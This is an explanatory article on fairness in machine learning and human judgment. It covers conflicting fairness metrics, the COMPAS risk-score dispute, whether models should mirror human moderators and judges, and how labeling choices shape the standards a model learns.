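# Fairness in machine learning and human judgment: should people and models use the same criteria?

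## What is being compared when people and models judge fairness?

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research into how statistical models treat the people they score. Banks use such models to estimate which applicants will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, social media companies to pick out posts for removal, and courts to estimate which defendants would commit a crime if released before trial. A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to past cases to capture patterns linking the recorded facts of a case to its outcome. They then use it to estimate the outcomes of new cases. Some of its estimates are wrong, and the errors can fall more heavily on one group than on another. Whether that makes the model unfair, in the ordinary sense of the word, is a moral question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the term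 "algorithmic fairness" has no special meaning, so people who argue about it are arguing about fairness itself, which is contested with or without computers.

People made all of these decisions before models existed, and they still make the final decision in court, so it is hard to avoid comparing the two. Should a model decide as an experienced judge or loan officer would? Should both have to pass the same test? Much of the evidence comes from criminal justice, where outcomes are comparatively easy to check because a defendant either turns up in court or does not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, reports that most tools now in use are older statistical formulas with a handful of inputs, not what many people would picture as machine learning. This matters less for fairness than one might expect, because the arithmetic of errors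 is the same for any procedure that sorts people, including a judge's intuition.

### From recorded facts to a decision

In a bail hearing, for example, a risk assessment tool uses a formula to turn recorded inputs, such as the defendant's age, the charges and any earlier arrests, into a score. The score estimates the chance of some outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. Someone has chosen a threshold, and the tool flags every defendant who scores above it as high risk. The judge sees the score or the flag and releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

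People are involved at every step of this chain. Police officers and clerks produce the records, developers choose which outcome to predict, and officials set the threshold. But most comparisons focus on the judge, whose task differs from the tool's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish several differences. A judge can use everything in the file as well as things nobody recorded, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner in court, can also affect the ruling. And a ruling need not be a prediction, since at sentencing the judge also weighs deterrence and just punishment. When a judge releases someone the tool flagged, the judge may have better information, may have made a mistake, or may be pursuing another aim, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

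Choosing the threshold requires a value judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a defendant has a probability r of reoffending. Flagging the defendant is a mistake with probability 1 − r, and not flagging them is a mistake with probability r. Let c be the harm of a wrong flag and k the harm of a missed reoffender. Flagging has the lower expected harm when (1 − r)c is less than rk, or when r is greater than c/(c + k). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning. But people seldom think they are equally bad. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. The lower figure puts the threshold at about 28%, and a ratio of 15 puts it at about 6%. A defendant with a 20% chance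 of reoffending would be flagged under the second estimate but not the first. More data about defendants would not settle which estimate to use, because the dispute is about how bad it is to lock somebody up needlessly.

Judges also have thresholds, though unwritten ones, so two judges could agree exactly on how dangerous a defendant is and still rule differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret some of the difference between strict and lenient judges as a difference in thresholds, with strict judges accepting more needless detentions to miss fewer crimes and lenient judges accepting the reverse.

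### Verdicts, reasons and standards

To ask whether people and models "share the same criteria" is to run together at least three questions.

One is about verdicts: do the person and the model reach the same decision on the same cases? Researchers can answer it by counting.

Another comparison is of judgment criteria, the considerations a decider uses to reach a verdict and the weight given to each. Matching verdicts are poor evidence of matching criteria. A judge and a tool may both decide against a nineteen-year-old with two earlier arrests and a serious new charge, the tool because of his age and record, the judge because of the charge. If the new charge were trivial, they would disagree. Two deciders with identical criteria can also disagree, either because their thresholds differ or because one applies the criteria less consistently at the end of a long day. Researchers can't rely on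 asking people what their criteria are, either. One study reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

The remaining question is what standard others hold the decider to. A court system might require that wrongful detentions fall equally on all groups, and apply this requirement to its tools, its judges, or both. The requirement concerns outcomes rather than reasons, so a judge and a model could both meet it while weighing entirely different facts, or both fail it even if they weighed the same facts in the same way. Someone could also want the same standard for judges and models but different criteria, for instance because a judge who only repeated the tool's reasoning would add nothing to it.

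A standard of this kind needs a measure. According to *Classification*, researchers have proposed dozens, most of them variations on three ideas.

### Three metrics and two groups

A hypothetical tool sorts 200 defendants, 100 each from groups A and B. In group A, 50 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 20 do. The base rate, which is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is therefore 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

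| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 48 | 12 |
| Flagged, and do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Not flagged, and reoffend | 2 | 8 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 18 | 72 |

Demographic parity requires the tool to flag every group at the same rate. Here it flags 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails this test.

Predictive parity requires that flagged people have the same chance of the outcome in every group. In group A, 48 of the 80 flagged people reoffend, and in group B, 12 of the 20 do. Both rates are 60%, so the tool satisfies predictive parity.

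Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group, and the tool fails on both. The false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but are wrongly flagged, is 64% in group A (32 of 50) and 10% in group B (8 of 80). The false negative rate, the share of people who do reoffend but are wrongly cleared, is 4% in group A (2 of 50) and 40% in group B (8 of 20).

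The same tool, used on the same 200 people, is therefore fair by one measure and grossly unfair by another. The first measure reflects the view of a judge reading the flags, who has no reason to ask which group a defendant belongs to, because a flag is right six times in ten in either group. The second reflects the view of a defendant who would not have reoffended. Her chance of being flagged is nearly two in three if she is in group A, but one in ten if she is in group B.

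Those error rates lead to unequal punishment when a flag has consequences. Chouldechova analyzed a simple policy in which flagged people receive a fixed additional penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups in average penalty equals the additional penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds ten days in jail, people who do not reoffend serve an average of 6.4 extra days in group A and one in group B. Reoffenders serve an average of 9.6 extra days in group A and six in group B.

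Each of the three metrics has weaknesses. Demographic parity suits settings where people think each group has an equal claim to what is being offered, such as jobs or college places, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime and sets it aside. A careless decision-maker can also satisfy it. *Classification* describes a firm that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects carefully from one and almost at random from the other. The second group then performs worse on the job and acquires a bad record that the firm created. Equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth about each person, which is a weakness when the records reflect past injustice. Predictive parity is closely related to calibration, which requires each score to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration without special effort,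 provided the model can infer group membership from its inputs. Showing that a model is calibrated is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that anyone worked to make the model fair.

### Why the metrics collide

Chouldechova's central result is an identity which implies that even a better tool may not pass all the tests. It takes only a few steps to derive.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. Write FNR for the false negative rate. The tool catches the rest of the reoffenders, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN correct flags. Now write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of flags that are correct. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Divide this by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N, and the result is the false positive rate:

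FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A the three factors are 1, 0.667 and 0.96, and their product is 0.64. For group B they are 0.25, 0.667 and 0.6, and their product is 0.10. Both products match the table.

The first factor is the odds of reoffending, which no tool designer controls. Predictive parity makes the second factor equal across the groups. If the designer also equalized the false negative rates, the third factor would be equal too, and group A's false positive rate would have to be four times group B's because its odds of reoffending are four times as high. In the example the ratio is 6.4 because the tool also misses fewer reoffenders in group A. The exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, which has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

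Giving up predictive parity to equalize error rates does not solve the problem. Suppose the designer fixes both error rates at 20% in each group. Group A then has 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, while group B has 16 of each, so a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take flags less seriously for group B, which would again mean treating defendants differently according to their group.

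Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for tools that give probabilities and not only flags. The first of their three conditions, calibration within groups, means that of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend. The other two, which correspond to equal error rates, are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups and that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

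The two groups above can illustrate the proof. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of reoffenders, which is 50 in group A and 20 in group B. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Then 50x + 50y = 50 for group A, and 80x + 20y = 20 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will not reoffend must score zero and everyone who will must score one. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but don't guarantee it. One tool that satisfies them gives everyone the same score, which makes it useless for predicting who will reoffend.

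Loosening the conditions doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Demographic parity is even harder to meet, because a perfect forecaster would flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and could equalize those numbers only by making mistakes on purpose.

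A court could not avoid the problem by leaving decisions to judges instead of algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result holds regardless of method, for human decision-makers as well as software, and *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) extends the principles of its study of pretrial release to people who follow structured rules. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others has a false positive rate in each group, whether or not anyone can measure it.

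### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016, some months before the proofs appeared. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool from a company then named Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and does not take race as an input. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later arrest records. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica counted any score above "low" (5 or more) as a flag and followed 7,214 people for two years.

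COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. It rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, looked at the same data and rejected the charge in *Response to ProPublica*. Its defense was predictive parity, which means that a flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this defense fairly well, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

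Both sides' calculations were correct. The base rates of reoffending in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. When base rates differ, the identity implies that an imperfect score with equal predictive value for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Criminal records did not fully explain the disparity, however. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offenses and seriousness of the charge.

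An error in ProPublica's data affects Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's own. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but the share of correct flags, on which Northpointe relied, must have been lower than the published tables suggest. A deeper problem is that "reoffending" in these records means a new arrest, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

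"We thought, can we fix it?" Jon Kleinberg recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, but four research groups, working separately, concluded that no score could meet both tests. Chouldechova calculated that to keep flags equally reliable while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it preferable, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of a flag differ, which a court can do by setting a separate threshold for each group. When she reworked the Broward scores so that the error rates matched, a flag was right 59% of the time for white defendants and 69% for Black ones. Her calculations don't settle whether the law would let a court use two thresholds. Broward County told ProPublica that it had changed nothing in how it used the scores.

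### What the mathematics leaves open

The old maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the COMPAS dispute because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, both sides can claim it. The maxim supports equalized odds if people count as alike when they go on to behave alike, and predictive parity if they count as alike when they have the same score.

Philosophers who defend one metric therefore need a further argument. Brian Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score that is stronger evidence for one group than for another treats people differently because of their group. Lily Hu replies that a tool calibrated for Black and white defendants, or for men and women, will still be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong, unless it is perfectly accurate. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King start from the idea that fairness requires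 a decider to care equally about each group, and they compare the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives. In the example, the ratio is 32 to 2 for group A and 8 to 8 for group B, as if officials were much less concerned about jailing a harmless person from group A than one from group B. They treat such a gap as only prima facie evidence of unfairness, which is sensible because applying the same threshold to two groups with different base rates can produce one.

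The case for equal error rates rests on a view about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that when a tool satisfies predictive parity, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty." *Classification* sets out the objection that the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ, so a designer who equalizes them has to make the tool worse for some group than it needed to be. Both sides have the algebra right, but they disagree about whether it is worse to burden the innocent unequally or to predict less well than one could. Other critics, including Ben Green and Lily Hu, doubt that an incompatibility between statistics makes fairness impossible, and Chouldechova herself describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one."

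In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court system choosing among three bail tools. The first is fairly accurate but overstates the risk of Black and male defendants more often than that of others. The second spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them for everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and spreads its errors as evenly as the second, but requires collecting much more sensitive personal data. The American and European policy documents they examined call for accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias but mostly do not rank them, so a critic can fault whichever tool the court chooses. Bambauer and Zarsky would count a tool as fair enough if its developers weighed the trade-offs deliberately and no law clearly set the priorities. Because this test concerns only how developers decide, defendants remain subject to whatever priorities the developers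 have.

They also ask whether the answer changes if judges without any tool are less accurate and more biased than all three. It may well, but only for someone who has already decided how to measure bias. "More biased" could refer to flagging rates, error rates or the reliability of a detention order, and a judge may do better than a model on one and worse on another. A survey can measure which one the public cares about most, and a legislature can write one into law. Either way, whoever makes the choice has to defend it as a judgment about what people owe one another.

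## Should a model judge cases as people do?

People disagree about whether a model should judge cases as people do. One way to defend a standard is to point to how people already judge. If experienced moderators would take a post down, it seems natural to want a model to do the same, for the same reasons. A post that once caused an argument at Facebook illustrates most of the disagreement.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) retells an episode at Facebook to show what happens when a company takes away its moderators' discretion. A post paired a photograph of a Black child in a white family with the words "a home is not a home without a pet." Viana Ferguson, then a Facebook moderator, thought it plainly racist, since there was no animal in the picture and "pet" could only mean the child. Facebook prohibited dehumanising speech, but Ferguson could not persuade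 her manager to remove the post, apparently because the rules did not cover meaning that came from an image and a caption together.

Suppose a model now reviews the post. Ferguson would remove it and her manager would leave it up, so developers told to make the model judge as people do would still not know what to build.

### Where a standard gets its meaning

A word like "dehumanising" comes without a test for applying it. The law has many such words, and the most studied is "reasonable." *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the claim that the word's legal meaning comes from ordinary use. In the United States, lay juries often decide whether somebody took reasonable care, and their instructions are so open-ended that jurors probably apply the word as they would outside court. Under the Dutch Civil Code, judges must consider public opinion, among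 other things, when deciding what is reasonable and fair. Some theorists also argue that the law should follow ordinary understanding, because people then have fair warning of what it requires and are more likely to comply. The philosopher John Gardner argued that lawmakers deliberately leave some questions to ordinary judgment because the relevant considerations are too varied for any rule.

If "dehumanising" works like this, a model that leaves the post up has misapplied the rule, because ordinary readers can tell what the caption means. The argument depends on the rule's meaning coming from ordinary use. Ferguson's manager seems to have assumed instead that the written rules were complete.

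Courts only partly accept that what people do, or say they would do, determines what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American negligence decision, the court held that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The UK Supreme Court went further in 2014. It held that witnesses' evidence about what they would have done would be beside the point, even if the witnesses were reasonable people, because the court applies an impersonal standard.

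Experiments suggest that people judge what is reasonable partly by what is common and partly by what is ideal, a "hybrid" theory that Tobia and colleagues defend. In one experiment they review, 99 American residents judged negligence cases after learning that either 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a precaution. The percentage affected their verdicts, but information about whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. The instructions mentioned "ordinary care," which may have led participants to give more weight to custom. Tobia and colleagues' own survey of 2,351 people in ten countries found a shared core in how people use the concept across languages and legal systems. So a model that learned only how most people behave would not have learned what they mean by "reasonable."

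### Reasons people can argue with

Another argument for mirroring concerns what decision-makers owe the people they judge. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss fairness as the absence of arbitrariness. On this view, decision-makers owe people a justification, and people need some way to check whether it took account of what mattered in their case. Correlations make poor justifications. Narayanan describes Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, which gave much higher scores to the same video after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. An applicant rejected on such grounds could hardly contest the decision. Even if bookshelves did correlate with good work, that would do little to justify the score, since, as the legal scholar Sandra Wachter has observed, data science can make almost any attribute look relevant.

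Suppose the model removes the post and its author objects. If the reason was that the picture contains no animal, so the caption must refer to the child, he can dispute it, perhaps by showing that he had cropped out a dog. But he has nothing to dispute if the post was removed because it statistically resembled others that moderators had removed.

Under this argument, a model must give reasons that people can recognise and that actually produced its decision, but it need not reach the same verdict as a person. People often fail to give such reasons themselves. American federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report research finding that judges appear to use only two, the similarity of the marks and the proximity of the goods. Arguing the other factors is therefore probably a waste of the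 client's money. Studies of copyright and of attorneys' fees have found similar gaps between the factors judges cite and those they appear to use.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can agree with people on every familiar case and still disagree with them on a new one. If the photograph also showed a puppy, for instance, the caption would be an ordinary remark about dogs. A model that had learned to remove any picture of a Black child captioned with the word "pet" would take down both versions, and one that checked only for slurs would leave both up. Each model would agree with Ferguson about one of the two pictures, and would get a perfect score on a test that included only that picture.

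*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a distinction researchers now draw between moral performance, which means producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them for appropriate reasons. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that testers should look for competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they think proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example if it helped to allocate organs for transplant. Testers can check only a sample of cases, so they need a reason to expect similar results in the rest.

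But that doesn't necessarily mean the model should copy people. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares moral judgment with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so it wouldn't be good at mathematics. The paper criticizes Delphi, an early system trained on people's moral verdicts, for the same reason. It also cites experiments from 2022 in which researchers changed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

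Those models are now old, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that later papers, too, have overstated how badly models reason. It re-examines an evaluation whose human-written scoring guides left out some reasonable lines of reasoning, so a model could lose marks for a good argument that the guides' writers had not expected. The worry about new cases is therefore a reason to want a model that reasons soundly, but it supports using human reasons only if those are the sound ones.

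### What a model would copy

The research on judges gives grounds to doubt that premise. The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covers experiments in which judges decided invented cases, and several found out-group bias, meaning less favourable treatment of people outside the judge's own group. Studies of real court records also support this doubt. The most convincing use courts that assign cases at random. Over many cases, each judge in these courts receives roughly the same mix, so a large gap between two judges' decisions must come from the judges themselves. The gaps are extreme in asylum and immigration cases. Judges also alternate between grants and refusals more than they should, as if a run of grants meant that a refusal was due. In an experiment on bail, a rule using just two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants, and a later study found the same pattern in the records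 of two British courts.

Not all of this is error. A simple rule can be surprisingly accurate, and some of the spread between judges reflects different thresholds rather than different abilities. Still, there seems to be little reason to want an asylum decision to depend on which judge hears the case, or to build that variation into a model deliberately.

A model trained on judges' rulings need not reproduce all their faults, however. One judge's quirks, or the effects of fatigue on a particular afternoon, tend to cancel out when a model is fitted to thousands of rulings by many judges. One model trained to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. But a bias that most of the judges share remains in the model. If most moderators misjudged the pet caption because they missed its point, a model trained on their decisions would misjudge it too, every time someone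 reposted the picture.

Two experiments compare language models with judges directly. In the first, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The earlier study's researchers had varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant had expressed regret or ridiculed the tribunal, a difference with no legal relevance. On average, the judges discounted precedent and were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done, even when prompted to imitate federal judges.

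The other experiment that Posner and Saran (2026) ran with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* used a more routine case. A driver had injured his passenger, and the court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions the case was in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. The 61 federal judges who had taken part chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while GPT-5 chose it every time.

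Posner and Saran don't assume that this makes GPT-5 the better judge. Loose standards are meant to leave room for discretion. Legal realists have long held that judges depart from the letter of the law for moral and practical reasons, and this may help keep the law acceptable to the public. If so, a model that never departs from it could endanger the rule of law. Posner and Saran leave open whether developers should train models on the law as written or the law as judges practise it. The realist defence fits the war crimes case better than the car accident case, where sympathy for either party made no difference to the judges. If the judges in the car accident case were departing from the law to do justice, it is unclear what kind of justice they had in mind.

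The advantage is reversed for the pet post. A model that followed Facebook's written rules as faithfully as GPT-5 followed Wyoming's would have sided with Ferguson's manager. Following a rule strictly works well when its author foresaw the case, and nobody at Facebook seems to have foreseen this one.

### Whose judgment, and what if it is wrong?

People also disagree too much for "human judgment" to be a single standard. Naudts and Vedder cite a survey of AI policy documents in which justice and fairness were among the notions that varied least between countries. But they call both "essentially contested," meaning that people use the same words and keep arguing about how to apply them. For the post, the relevant judgment might be Ferguson's, her manager's, the average user's, or that of Black users in particular. If a platform chooses the average user's, the majority decides what counts as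 demeaning to a minority.

Voting does not always produce an answer either. Suppose three moderators rank three options: removing a post, putting a warning label on it, and leaving it alone.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator 1 | Remove | Label | Leave |
| Moderator 2 | Label | Leave | Remove |
| Moderator 3 | Leave | Remove | Label |

Two of the three prefer removing to labelling, two prefer labelling to leaving, and two prefer leaving to removing, so whatever the platform does, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that later theorists, led by Kenneth Arrow, proved that any method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one very mild condition of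 reasonableness.

Even unanimous moderators could be wrong. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, because "people could be mistaken," and that a model therefore cannot become ethical only by learning from their choices. If nine in ten users surveyed found the caption funny and harmless, most people who understand it would still say that it likened a child to an animal, and that the survey had revealed something about the users. Anyone who says this accepts that ordinary use alone does not fix what counts as dehumanising. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* reasoned similarly about negligence, holding that an industry's common practice does not settle what care is required.

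In practice, a model may also lack information that the judge uses. If two defendants have identical files but only one shows remorse in court, the judge may release that one and detain the other. A model trained on the files receives the same case twice with opposite outcomes, so it can learn at best that such defendants are released half the time. More files would not help it reproduce the judge's decisions. This is less of a problem for online posts, because a moderator and a model usually have the same image and caption. But a filter that processed only text would still have the problem when a caption is harmless without its image.

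### Copying a better version of human judgment

Many people would say that a model should copy human judgment at its best. Gabriel distinguishes six things a designer could align a system with, and they lead to different decisions about the post.

| Target | What the system does | What might happen to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What it is told, literally | It stays, since no written rule covers it |
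| Expressed intentions | What the person giving instructions meant | It goes, if the authors of the rule meant to ban dehumanising speech in any form |
| Revealed preferences | What people's behaviour suggests they prefer | It stays, and may spread, if users click on it |
| Informed preferences | What people would want if rational and informed | It goes, if those who missed the meaning would object once they understood |
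| Interests | What is objectively good for people | It depends on how the child's interests weigh against the author's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | It depends on whose values |

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a complete answer, because preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Preferences are adaptive when people have learned to want little because they have never had much. For example, a user accustomed to insults might scroll past this one, and her clicks would then give a model no complaint to learn from.

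Informed preferences come closest to the idea of people at their best. A platform could ask what its moderators would decide if they were rested, had time to talk it over, and knew something about how racists have compared Black people to animals. That would correct a manager who had missed the joke, but not one who understood it and liked it. Gabriel makes this point through David Hume, who held that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming others. The platform could add that ideal judges must also have decent aims, but then people would have the same disagreement over what "decent" means. Idealised judgment is a usable target only if people would mostly agree once they were informed and had time to think. That is plausible for the pet caption, but much less so for abortion or blasphemy.

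Gabriel's own response is to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than for the true morality. One method, from John Rawls, is to choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing who one will be. Someone who might turn out to be the child, the author of the post or the owner of the platform would surely want a rule against dehumanising speech. They would also want the rule to be clear enough that harmless posts are not removed. The method explains why a platform should have such a rule, but it is less useful for deciding borderline cases.

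### Shared aims or shared reasons

Sharing only aims with a model may not be enough, because an aim, once written down, usually leaves out something people cared about. Everyone at the platform wants users to encounter less dehumanising speech, but a model could reduce it by removing every photograph of a Black person whose caption mentions an animal, including a Black family's picture of their new dog. Narayanan draws here on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract but discover them by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom was right, people can't give a model their aims without their rules, because they know their aims largely through the rules and cases they have accepted. Narayanan thinks organ allocation has already suffered from this problem, because the shift to algorithms gave utilitarian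 considerations priority over others with little public awareness or debate.

The remaining compromise is for the model to share people's reasons but not their errors, which seems right for the post. A good reviewer, human or not, should notice that there is no animal in the picture, so "pet" must mean the child, and that likening a child to a pet demeans him. Whether the reviewer is tired or belongs to the same group as the author shouldn't affect the decision.

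But someone has to decide which parts of human judgment are errors. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors assessed therapists who had judged how dangerous a patient was. When the jurors learned that the patient had later become violent, 24% called the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when they learned that there had been no violence and 9% when they learned nothing about the outcome. The therapist had done the same thing each time, so most psychologists call this hindsight bias. Others reply that punishing bad outcomes can be useful because it teaches people to take care. A similar question would arise if strangers saw the pet post and began to harass the family. Moderators might well judge the caption more harshly then, and a developer would have to decide whether the model should too.

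We can't use human verdicts to decide which human verdicts are mistakes, so this compromise needs another standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing models against structural conditions instead of a human baseline, before anyone chooses what to align them with. This avoids treating one group's answers as the truth. But meeting structural conditions presumably isn't enough, because a bigot's views may also be coherent.

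### Is the model the right thing to ask about?

All of these positions treat the model as a judge whose decisions and reasons can be compared with a person's. Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook that includes the chapter *Classification*, thinks much of the debate starts with the wrong question. He argues that asking whether algorithms can be fair can mean asking either of two questions. One is about the statistical properties of the algorithm, which is only one component of a decision-making system. He thinks this question has little bearing on outcomes, harms or justice, and is "effectively a category error." The other is about the whole system, including the organisation that makes the decisions, the people it makes them about and the society around them. He considers this question sensible, but says nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm.

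His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where introducing a risk assessment tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more in response to the tool than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An audit of the tool's scores would not have found the cause. Judges who override such tools often do so for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants.

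If Narayanan is right, whether a model reasons like a moderator matters less than whether the organisation can recognise and correct a bad decision. The pet post supports him, because people judged it and the result was still poor. Facebook had required its moderators to apply detailed rules without discretion, so a developer who used their official decisions as the human benchmark would have been copying the rulebook. Narayanan cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that a caseworker can rethink the policy while deciding a strange case, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with great confidence. They add that the algorithm changes only after feedback or new data. Narayanan would like automated systems to explain their decisions, handle some appeals, and either adapt to a new kind of case or pass it to a person.

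His thesis changes the question of mirroring but does not fully remove it. He and his co-authors still accept that a gap in error rates can be a sign of discrimination in the wider system, so the algorithm's statistics remain relevant even to him. His recommended arrangement also relies on the model to recognise unusual cases. Before it could send the pet post to somebody with the authority to amend the rules, the model would have to detect that the picture contains no pet and that this matters, which is roughly what Ferguson tried to tell her manager.

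## How is a model taught human standards of judgment?

Developers mostly teach a model human standards by example. They collect cases, pay people to label them, and train a model to predict how people would label new cases. A platform trying to catch posts like the pet photograph would have to decide what to ask its labelers, whom to hire, and what to do when they disagree. Each of these choices changes the standard the model learns. Other methods ask people for more than labels, such as comparisons between applicants or fairness criteria in their own words.

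### Facts or verdicts

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. Developers can ask people whether the dog in each photograph is large, then have a program apply the ban. The answers are descriptive labels, because the question is factual. Developers can also show people the ban and ask whether each dog breaks it, which produces normative labels. Descriptive labels look more objective, and they are often cheaper because developers can reuse data collected for another purpose. If the rule depends only on the facts, both methods should give the same verdicts.

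Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. They invented four codes, each with three forbidden features.

| Code | Any one of these breaks it |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
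| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive in appearance |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 paid workers from the United States and Canada labeled each item in each condition. Workers in the descriptive condition answered yes or no about each of the three features without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Workers in the normative condition read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

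The factual questions produced more violations overall. On average, the share of workers finding a violation in an item differed between the two conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. The factual questions produced fewer violations for some items, so the net increase was smaller, at under 8 points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs.

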